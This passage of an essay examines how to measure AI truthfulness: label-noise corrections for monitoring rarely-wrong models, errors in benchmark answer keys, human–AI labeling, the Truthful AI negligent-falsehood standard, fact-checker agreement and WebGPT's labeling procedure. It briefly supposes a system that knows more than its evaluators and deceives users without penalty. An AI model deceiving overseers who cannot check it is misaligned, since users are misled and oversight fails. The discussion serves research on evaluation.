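The Dawid–Skene model can separate lenient labelers from strict ones and reliable labelers from unreliable ones, but it can't show why a labeler is unreliable. A labeler who errs on 5% of claims when working carefully but guesses on one claim in five has an overall error rate of 14%. Another who never guesses but finds the work harder can have the same rate.

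The model also assumes that every claim has a correct verdict. When labelers disagree about the claim on Parisians, it counts the verdict to which it assigns a lower probability, usually the minority's, as a mistake. Like WeCheck, it treats labelers' mistakes as independent, so if most of them label "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone" as accurate, it will probably rate the one who looked up the patent as less reliable. More elaborate versions give each claim its own difficulty, but only outside evidence can reveal a mistake that most labelers share.

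### Monitoring a model that is rarely wrong

The same arithmetic causes worse trouble when researchers monitor a model that makes few mistakes. Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* suggests that a truthful assistant should aim to avoid negligent falsehoods in 99.9% of its unhedged claims in ordinary use. He calls the number indicative and says it may need revising.

Suppose a model exactly meets this target, and a human or automatic checker reviews 100,000 of its claims. The checker catches 90% of the negligent falsehoods and wrongly flags 2% of the other claims.

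| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent falsehoods | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other claims | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The checker reports a rate of about 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate. Only about 4% of its flags are real mistakes by the model, or one for every 22 false flags.

Label noise also distorts comparisons between models. If a second model states negligent falsehoods five times as often as the first, the checker flags 2.4% of its claims, only slightly more than the first model's 2.1%. A small difference in style could reverse the order. If the better model's style leads the checker to flag 2.5% of its sound claims, its reported rate rises to 2.6% and it appears worse.

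Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Let *c* be the share of falsehoods the checker catches, *f* the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, and *π* the true rate of falsehoods. The share of claims it flags is

*p* = *cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*),

so

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

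*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for judge models. The formula applies the previous section's correction for training labels to the share of flagged claims, and its denominator is again Youden's index *J*. In the example, the correction recovers the true rate, (0.02088 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.1%.

But researchers have to estimate *f*, and when the true rate is low, a small error in that estimate can badly distort the corrected rate. If they estimate 1.9% instead of 2%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If they estimate 2.1%, it comes out below zero.

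Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here it is roughly

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*_s + *π*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*_f] / (*c* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of claims the checker has judged. People must also label a calibration set, which contains *m*_s sound claims and *m*_f falsehoods and provides the estimates of *f* and *c*. Running an automatic checker on more claims shrinks the first term but does nothing for the other two. When falsehoods are rare, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the sound claims.

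In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge model wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers, wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones and passes 30% overall. About 200 calibration examples bring the confidence interval below 10 points. That precision is fine for a model that scores near the middle of the range, but useless for Hilton's target. Reaching a margin of ±0.1 points in the example above would take about 97,000 sound claims labeled by people. If the people made no mistakes, they could reach the same margin by labeling roughly 3,800 randomly chosen claims, without using the checker.

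Another method, PPI++, starts from the error rate that people find in a hand-labeled sample. It then adjusts that rate if the checker flags a larger or smaller share of claims in the full set than in the sample. This avoids the unstable division, but even with unlimited machine-checked claims, it would save only about 4% of the hand labeling, because the flags carry so little information about which claims are false.

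*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a checker can be calibrated once and used on every model only if it errs at the same rates on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and corrected the totals with error rates from 164 pairs. The model misclassified 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, and it acknowledges that it had to assume constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. That may be good enough for estimating how often common events occur, but a false-flag rate known only to within several percentage points can't support an estimate of 0.1%.

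When falsehoods are rare, having people recheck the flags is usually better. If they check a random 500 of the 2,088 flags, they should find about 22 real falsehoods. Scaling up to all the flags and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimated falsehood rate of 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.04 percentage points. At ten minutes per flag, this takes 83 hours. An error in the catch rate changes the result only slightly. If the checker catches only 80% of falsehoods, the true rate is 0.11%.

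The rechecking has to be very accurate, however. If people confirm 5% of the wrong flags, they add about 24 true claims to the count of 22 real falsehoods, roughly doubling the estimate. An ambiguous procedure can easily produce that many errors.

### Errors in the answer keys

So far, the researchers' own answers have counted as correct. Known-answer items and calibration sets both need an answer key, which people write under the same kinds of instructions as other labels.

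Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, audited four datasets that test whether a text agrees with a source. They took 160 examples from each and had four language models, including GPT-4, judge them using four prompts. Whenever the combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreements.

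| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The answer key wrongly marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with its source, which described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. Across the four datasets, the researchers sided with the models in 84 of their 182 disagreements with the key. When the models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, they were right more than two thirds of the time. Correcting the labels raised the language models' measured performance by up to 15%, because many of the mistakes attributed to them had been errors in the key.

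These were models from 2023 and 2024, but newer datasets have similar problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example paired a document with a statement, and the key recorded whether the document supported it. Four language models judged every example. Where at least one disagreed with the key, three judge models checked its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. In 344 examples, the reasoning against the key passed all three checks.

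Two researchers then read each of these, spending about four minutes on each example. They found that the key was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the key was clearly right in only 68. In one ambiguous example, an annotator had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on how far a number, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, could be rounded.

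The corrections changed the ranking of the models. Seo and colleagues scored each model by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and then averages them. These were the top five on the original labels, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Score on original labels | Score after corrections | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
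| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

MiniCheck is a small model built for fact verification. On the original labels, it narrowly beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, so a developer might have chosen it as the cheaper and better option. On the corrected labels, it scored 4.2 points below o1.

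Both audits looked only at examples on which a language model disagreed with the key. If the key and all the models made the same mistake, nobody checked that example. The number of errors found is therefore a minimum, and models that resemble the ones used for screening get an advantage. People reviewed the screening models' disagreements with the key and corrected many labels in their favour, but never reviewed disagreements that only MiniCheck would have had. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to reduce this bias. But o1 may well share tendencies with o3-mini, a screening model also from OpenAI, so some of MiniCheck's fall could be due to the screening method. Checking a random sample of the unchecked examples would help to settle this.

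Selection also makes the scores on the ambiguous examples hard to interpret. An example could enter this group only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so strong models were bound to score badly on it. o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, both far below what guessing would achieve. Seo and colleagues suspect another cause, which is that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently.

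The 276 wrong or ambiguous examples, about 16% of the total, also don't show how common such problems are in the original benchmarks. The researchers had already removed about 42% of the examples because a language model had judged the statements ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they had balanced the two labels. They warn against generalizing the 16% figure. Researchers have also had to clean the answer key of SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer each.

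### Adjudication and revisable keys

The usual remedy for disagreement is adjudication, in which the labelers discuss a case or a third person decides. Adjudication removes careless mistakes, and both audits relied on it, but it can also give a confident label to a case that is really ambiguous. In Seo and colleagues' first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. The researchers rechecked many of the disputed cases to rule out mistakes, and kept the ambiguous ones in a separate group instead of forcing a verdict.

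Discussion can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. In a pilot reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), several people checked claims from research reports written by AI systems. Second annotators working even slightly outside their specialty often deferred to the first, which raised the agreement rate. To keep deference from inflating this rate, researchers can record everyone's verdict before any discussion and calculate agreement from those verdicts.

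For their main study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the field they were checking. Each student proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose three reports to check. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Most were real sentences that the researchers had changed to contain an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The students knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

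Working alone, the expert students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The test claims were not a typical sample, because 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. A student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the students accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. On the ordinary claims, where the final key marks 27% as unsupported, students with the same error rates would be right about 87% of the time. But experts who miss nearly half of the false claims are not a reliable source of known answers.

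The researchers then revised the answer key through a procedure called audit-then-score. An AI system judged each claim, and where it disagreed with the key, it had to submit a verdict with evidence. The expert compared this with the key's existing reasoning and accepted whichever was stronger. The researchers scored the AI system against the key only after these revisions.

In the first round of audits, the AI system was right on about 73% of the test claims. When the system was right and the expert had been wrong, the expert switched to the correct answer in 32 of 40 cases. When the expert had been right and the system was wrong, the expert kept the original answer in 19 of 23 cases. This raised the experts' accuracy to 80.4%, higher than either had achieved alone. Two more rounds with stronger systems raised it to 85.3% and then 90.9%, though some of the improvement may have come from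 looking at the same claims again.

The project took over 400 hours of expert and in-house work. The audits took less time than the original labeling. On the test set, the first round of unaided labeling accounted for 65.5% of the experts' time, and the last round of audits took less than 6% because fewer disagreements remained. Auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements would have reached 89.5% accuracy, and auditing one quarter would have reached 76.2%. Requiring a second AI system to approve each revision slightly lowered the final accuracy.

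In 16 of the 143 test cases, the expert and the first AI system were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. Only a disagreement triggers a review, so a shared mistake stays in the key until a later system disagrees with it. Keys revised this way can also drift towards the tendencies of the systems whose disagreements prompt the revisions. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also tie every published score to a particular version of the key, because revising the key can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

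### Dividing the work between people and AI

Experts can also save time by leaving some claims entirely to an AI system. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of runs that reached the most common verdict.

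The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from results on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

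Jain and colleagues also showed the crowd workers different parts of the AI rater's output. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant improvement overall. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and no worse where it was wrong. With this evidence and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%.

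The AI rater scored about 1,640 sentences without human review and got roughly 125 of them wrong. These high-confidence errors make up about three quarters of the errors that remain in the combined system. Improving the crowd or the evidence can't fix them. The only way to find them is to have people check a random sample of the sentences the AI rated with high confidence.

Showing evidence also stopped making a significant difference as the workers gained experience. In a later round, individual workers with no help were right 82.7% of the time, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgments worse. A project that adopts such a system has to keep testing its labelers with and without the help, which again requires claims with reliable answers.

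## The negligent-falsehood standard and the question of who decides

Every check in the previous section compares a verdict with an answer already accepted as correct. With a vague or disputed claim, somebody first has to decide what a correct verdict would be. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set out a procedure for this in *Truthful AI*. They wanted standards that a regulator or industry body could enforce, and they built them around the negligent falsehood.

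The definition has two parts because neither evaluators nor AI systems can always tell what is false. Evaluators therefore ask whether a statement was too likely to be false, and they count it against the system only if an AI system could feasibly have recognized the problem. Why the system made the statement doesn't matter, so evaluators don't have to work out what it believed.

### From a statement to a verdict

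The procedure starts by interpreting the statement. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues would keep both readings and weight each by how likely a listener is to take the statement that way, since the aim is to protect listeners from deception. If, hypothetically, 90% of listeners would think of height, the statement scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. In a conversation about the volume of mountains, the weights might be reversed, and the same sentence would score 0.1.

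A statement may also contain several claims, as in "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco". Evaluators judge each claim separately, but they take earlier claims into account, since those can change its meaning or contradict it.

Next, evaluators give each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it is a looser measure of how accurate the claim is. The evaluators should have ample resources and all the known facts, including any that came out after the system made the statement. Evans and colleagues also want them to hear evidence from the system's side, explain at least some decisions in detail, and keep reconsidering old judgments so that one mistaken ruling doesn't permanently deter AI systems from repeating a true claim.

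A group of benchmark AI systems then scores the same claim. Their developers train them to predict the evaluators' scores and limit their resources, so that the benchmark reflects what an AI system could reasonably recognise. In symbols, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of reading *i*, *g*ᵢ the evaluators' score for it and *b*ᵢ the benchmark's. The two weighted scores are

*G* = Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ and *B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ,

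and the claim is a negligent falsehood if both *G* and *B* fall below a threshold *τ*.

Under the benchmark, a system isn't blamed for mistakes it couldn't have avoided. On 16 March 2022, the day after a new antenna made the Eiffel Tower taller, a model without web access might have given its height as 324 metres. The evaluators would score that low, but benchmark systems with the same information would score it high, so the mistake would not be negligent. This reasoning would not excuse a model that could easily have looked up the height.

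Evans and colleagues also considered judging a statement against what other AI systems would have said in the same position. If a system selling hats claims that they block almost all UV light when they block only UVB, and nearly every other hat-selling system would have been more accurate, the claim is negligent. This test fails if one system dominates the market, or if every seller has the same reason to exaggerate. Scoring avoids the need for a comparable system in every trade, but Evans and colleagues admit that people may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare two.

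### Scoring the claim about Parisians

"Parisians loved it from the start" has at least two readings. All the numbers here are invented.

| Reading | Weight | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisians loved the tower from its opening in 1889 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Parisians loved it from the start of construction in 1887 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Weighted score | | 0.31 | 0.36 |

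The evaluators' total is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.308. If the threshold is 0.4, both totals are below it, so the claim is a negligent falsehood.

The verdict depends on a detail the paper leaves open. The paper suggests that evaluators might combine the two kinds of score for each reading before taking the weighted sum. If they keep the higher score each time, to give the system the benefit of the doubt, the first reading gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.3. The total is 0.42, and the claim passes.

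Different evaluators following the same instructions would also disagree about the inputs. One who thinks most listeners have 1887 in mind might swap the weights and get 0.21. Another might take the crowds at the exhibition as strong evidence, score the first reading at 0.8 and get 0.49.

The simplest score for a whole passage is the average of its claims' scores. If the other three claims score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the example passage averages 0.57. Evans and colleagues worry that an average lets many half-truths outweigh one clear lie, so they suggest measuring the falsity of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. A draft protocol that they left out of the paper used *a* = 4, which was admittedly a guess. Four claims that are each 75% accurate are together as bad as one complete falsehood when *a* is 1, but only a sixty-fourth as bad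 when *a* is 4. In the example passage, the claim that Eiffel worked alone accounts for 58% of the total falsity when *a* is 1 and 80% when *a* is 4.

Any per-claim average also rewards padding. A model that added "The tower is in Paris" would raise its average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.66 without correcting any errors. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures to reduce this effect.

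### Cheap checks and full investigations

The full procedure costs too much for routine use, so Evans and colleagues treat it as an ideal that cheaper checks are designed to predict. At the lowest level of checking, anyone could run public software on a mildly suspicious statement. At the highest level, a panel of specialists, or a jury of ordinary people with time to learn the subject, would investigate at length and publish a report. A case moves up when the cheap check's result is highly uncertain, or perhaps when somebody will pay for the full investigation, such as the person or company the system acts for. Few cases reach the highest level, so each can get a lot of attention. If people come to trust those verdicts, they have some reason to trust the cheap checks designed to predict them.

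Neither way of sending a statement to a higher tier catches a confident mistake that favours the system being scored. The first skips confident judgements by definition, just as Jain and colleagues' system left its AI rater's confident errors unreviewed. The second depends on a company paying for a review, and a company has no reason to do so for a falsehood that passed, though it may well pay to overturn a wrongful accusation. If developers then used the reviewed cases to improve the cheap checks, they would mostly correct excessive strictness. Sending a random sample of statements to the top tier would offset this bias.

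### Too loose for training

Of the three properties Hilton asks for, the procedure does best on feasibility, at least if the cheap tier handles most claims. It does worst on ambiguity. Hilton thought it would need to be "much more precise" for practical use. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, likewise found "a substantial gap" between the paper's principles and the highly specific criteria that training requires. Hilton co-led WebGPT, so these opinions are not independent, but the example above supports them. The evaluators choose the weights, the scores and the threshold, and reasonable choices can put the claim about Parisians on either side of that threshold.

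A scale from 0 to 1 itself adds noise. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports on crowd workers who used several rating scales to judge statements from two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. Judgments of the same statements on different scales correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for PolitiFact's statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Even the ranking of statements by accuracy changed with the scale. Well-resourced evaluators would probably do better than crowd workers, but they would need worked examples showing what a score such as 0.3 means.

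The remaining property is that selecting high-scoring text does good. If every benchmark system rated as true the claim that Eiffel designed the tower alone, *B* would be high, and a model could repeat the claim without being negligent, even though it would misinform the reader. That leniency makes sense when a verdict leads to a penalty for the developer. For training, the evaluators' score *G* is the better target, because a model can be corrected without deciding whether it is to blame.

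### When the system knows more than its evaluators

The procedure relies on evaluators understanding a topic at least as well as the system they judge. If they don't, they must either penalise claims they can't verify, which deprives users of accurate information the system could provide, or accept those claims, which lets the system deceive users without penalty.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions. That is no longer a safe assumption for fact-checking. In Huang and colleagues' study, the first AI system judged the test claims more accurately than PhD students working alone in their own fields. A group of experts with more time might have been more accurate than both.

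Evaluators can sometimes check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Scientists can test an AI-predicted protein structure in the laboratory, and weak Go players can find the better of two moves by having strong programs play on from each. But evaluators can't run an experiment to check a claim about how Parisians felt in 1887.

Beyond such cases, Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators stop relying on unaided human judgment of individual statements. Researchers would develop training methods that produce truthful systems even on topics people can't check. Evaluators would then verify that a developer had used those methods, or use systems they already trust to judge the ones they don't. Both options need a first trustworthy system. The simplest hope is that a model trained to be truthful where people can check will stay truthful where they can't, but Evans and colleagues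 call it "very unclear" whether this would hold. They say that having no working method by the time one is needed would be cause for extreme concern. Their proposal is therefore a research programme, and the procedure itself has no step for claims its evaluators can't judge.

### Contested claims

Some questions have no settled answer, or even an agreed probability. Evans and colleagues use the effect of minimum wages on unemployment as an example, because people can confidently disagree about it without either side making an obvious error. They suggest penalising overconfident answers and allowing any answer that is sufficiently unconfident. Under this rule, a system could not state flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but it could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people interpret the evidence differently.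 It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

A precise probability counts as a confident statement, not a hedge. Evaluators can penalise the statement that all the evidence, weighed together, makes God exactly 72% likely to exist, whether they think that number is too high or too low.

The rule saves evaluators from ruling on the hardest questions and lets AI systems challenge a mistaken consensus. It also encourages those systems to hedge. Evans and colleagues expect developers to avoid constant caveats because they would irritate users. But the model is trained on the labels, and if labelers can penalise a confident claim but never a hedged one, its safest policy is to hedge everything. The project would therefore have to reward informative answers separately.

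One early reader of the paper pointed out that people also disagree about which questions are controversial. A committed partisan may see the opposing view as bad faith, and no caveat will make it acceptable to them.

### Who makes the judgment calls

Some judgment calls remain however precise the instructions are, and people with different politics will often make them differently. Alignment researchers call the question of whose judgment to use "who to align to". Hilton would work on procedures first. Most statements are not politically sensitive, so he expects better procedures to improve accuracy more in the short term than the same effort spent on choosing whom to ask. That choice is also political, which makes it harder to research. And until researchers have explored the possible procedures, nobody knows which judgment calls are unavoidable.

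Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who had given feedback on Hilton's draft, replied that the problem was worse than the question suggested. He said that everyone is biased, including himself, and that a system that tells people what they would have concluded after investigating in their usual biased way will make them surer of what they already think. He described such a system as "aligned to your current ideology, not to you". He hoped that researchers would collect data from people across the political spectrum and let users choose a political affiliation and see how the answers changed.

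That would help a curious user, but someone who chose their own side and never switched would get the system Kokotajlo warned about. His objection also supports following Hilton's order of work, because if a loose procedure lets all labelers follow their own bias, changing the labelers only replaces one bias with another.

Hilton suggested some procedures that people of different politics might trust. Labelers could judge a text with its political markers hidden, or the procedure could make explicit how much weight each kind of evidence gets. For certain questions, two sides could argue before a judge.

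Hiding the markers would address another *Truthful AI* reader's complaint that professional fact-checkers choose between strict and loose readings to suit the speaker. The reader cited two PolitiFact ratings. Donald Trump had denied that there were any guns at all on a certain occasion, and Joe Biden had denied that certain people could spread the coronavirus. Both were universal claims with a few counterexamples. According to the reader, PolitiFact took Trump's claim literally and rated it false, but took Biden's loosely and found it only exaggerated.

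A defender of explicit rules replied that Trump deserved a somewhat larger penalty because he had added the word "whatsoever", which stresses the literal meaning. The counterargument was that Biden's "cannot" is stronger still, because it rules out even the possibility. Careful readers who compared the two wordings side by side still ranked them in opposite orders.

*Truthful AI* offers a partial remedy, because it allows one group to interpret statements and another to check them. If the first group sets the weights for the strict and loose readings without knowing who spoke, it can't favour anyone, even if some people would have chosen other weights. Showing whether fact-checkers are biased in general, however, requires comparing many verdicts rather than two ratings.

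### How often fact-checkers agree

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 by two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact. They used text-matching software to find 749 claims that both had checked. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of these (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 to see why the ratings differed.

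| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, while PolitiFact rated it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was between Snopes and PolitiFact, over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Both rated the claim that he had said this of illegal immigrants. Snopes thought he meant illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it mostly false. They disagreed about how to interpret the text, which is the step that *Truthful AI* puts first,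 and not about what it said.

One contradiction in 749 pairs is reassuring for readers who want to know whether to believe a rumour, but less so for anyone who needs matching labels. Excluding the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim, Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings 75% of the time. One of the 59 pairs that differed in focus was about a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Both found that salaries had not changed, but Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because office budgets had gone up. A reward model trained on both would receive two different scores for the same facts.

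Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in statements by President Trump. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% also appeared in *The Washington Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false. The agreement on falsehood was partly built in, because the database contained only statements that the *Post* had already judged false or misleading. Comparisons with other fact-checkers and with President Biden's first hundred days showed no sign that ideology had an effect.

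Earlier studies summarised by Lee and colleagues suggest that agreement between fact-checkers depends on the kind of claim. Lim's 2018 comparison of PolitiFact and the *Post* used 1,503 fact-checks, according to *FACTors* (2025). The two agreed more often on obvious truths and falsehoods than on claims in between. In 2015, Marietta and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed about the existence of climate change but not about the consequences of the national debt.

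None of this quite tests whether rules produce agreement across political lines. The people at these organisations share a profession and often consult the same sources, and PolitiFact sometimes cites Snopes. They could agree with each other and still seem biased to half the country.

### Politically mixed crowds

A more direct test is to give the same items to people with different politics. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes a study in which professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults judged each of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds balanced between liberals and conservatives matched the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time, no better than crowds chosen at random. Machine learning raised the best crowds to 68%, close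 to the professionals' 69.4% on the same articles.

A 2021 study by Allen and colleagues had been much more favourable to crowds. It found that small, politically balanced crowds agreed with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agreed with each other. Its participants read only headlines and opening sentences, and many of the articles were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Balancing a crowd politically may cancel out opposing biases, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody in the crowd has looked up.

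Requiring raters to consult evidence seems to improve their judgments. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), workers rated items from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Some of them first had to search for evidence or review evidence that others had found. With either requirement, many more items had a consensus at one end of the scale, and partisan bias fell. This is the strongest evidence here for Hilton's view that a better procedure can narrow political disagreement before anyone settles who the labelers should be.

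### Wikipedia and Community Notes

Wikipedia applies its rules to far more politically sensitive text than any labeling project. Under its verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that a reliable published source supports a claim, even a true one, and an editor who wants to keep a challenged claim has to supply the source. Its neutrality policy asks editors to describe the significant published views in proportion to their prominence. "Parisians loved it from the start" would probably become one sentence about the artists' protest and another about the crowds in 1889. Like the rule on unconfident statements, this replaces a disputed claim with claims that people can check.

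Hilton concedes that not everyone trusts Wikipedia, despite its clear rules. The policy narrows the argument, but editors must still agree on which sources are reliable, and the political dispute often resurfaces there.

Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to attach corrections to posts, builds political agreement into the calculation. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

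*μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u*f*_n,

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*_u the user's general leniency, and *f*_u and *f*_n the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings. The remaining term, *i*_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints explain. X displays a note only if this term is high enough.

In an invented example that ignores *μ* and *i*_u, nine raters in ten have a viewpoint of +1 and the tenth has −1. A partisan note with *f*_n = 0.6 and *i*_n = 0.1 gets 0.7 from the majority and −0.5 from the minority, an average of 0.58. A note with *f*_n = 0.1 and *i*_n = 0.5 gets 0.6 and 0.4, which also averages 0.58. A simple vote can't separate them, but the algorithm ranks the second higher because its *i*_n is higher.

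The only comparison with professional verdicts at hand is several years old. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at posts with both a note and a reply linking to a professional fact-check. The majority verdicts matched in 80.2% of cases, with much more agreement on posts considered misleading than on the rest. Note writers and people who replied with fact-checks rarely chose the same posts, so the figure covers an unusual subset. Community Notes can also show no note when raters disagree, whereas a scoring procedure has to return a number for every text.

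### Written standards and a mixed panel

The most recent evidence comes from *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals of varied outlooks about how they judge political information, and turned the interviews into guidelines. Specialists then applied the guidelines to answers from AI systems, and senior experts settled disputes. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

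| What the specialists judged | Alpha on new items |
|---|---|
| The type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether a biased answer leans left or right | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim is supported | 0.39 |

Rewriting the guidelines had helped with source types, raising alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on an earlier set. The specialists agreed far more about neutrality than about whether a claim had support, even though neutrality sounds subjective. For neutrality they followed a flowchart with different rules for each kind of question, while for claims they had to decide how much evidence was enough. According to Wilde and colleagues, the specialists mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the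 UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit.

Test results for four AI models suggest that scoring sources is a poor substitute for checking claims, even though people can agree about sources. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source quality, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for its sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claims. An AI judge produced these figures and tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two models is large.

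Each alpha describes a panel as a whole, so the alphas don't show whether experts with opposing politics disagreed more than others. They do show that the hardest judgment call is who gets the benefit of the doubt. *NewsBench* tells its experts to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise to mark it true, even if it is ambiguous. "Parisians loved it from the start" would probably be marked true. Under *Truthful AI*, with the invented scores and a threshold of 0.4, the same sentence is a negligent falsehood.

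## WebGPT's procedure for comparing cited answers

*NewsBench* gives an ambiguous claim the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI did the opposite in 2021 with WebGPT, the more practical of the two projects that Hilton's request starts from. WebGPT's labelers counted a claim against an answer unless a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it, and they didn't have to find out whether the claim was true.

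WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, that could operate a text-only web browser. It used text commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it stopped browsing, it answered the question using the passages it had quoted, which became the answer's references. To train it, OpenAI paid people to compare two answers to the same question, each with its own references. Almost all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from Reddit.

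### The seven steps

*WebGPT* sets out the comparison as follows:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or if the model ought not to answer it. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
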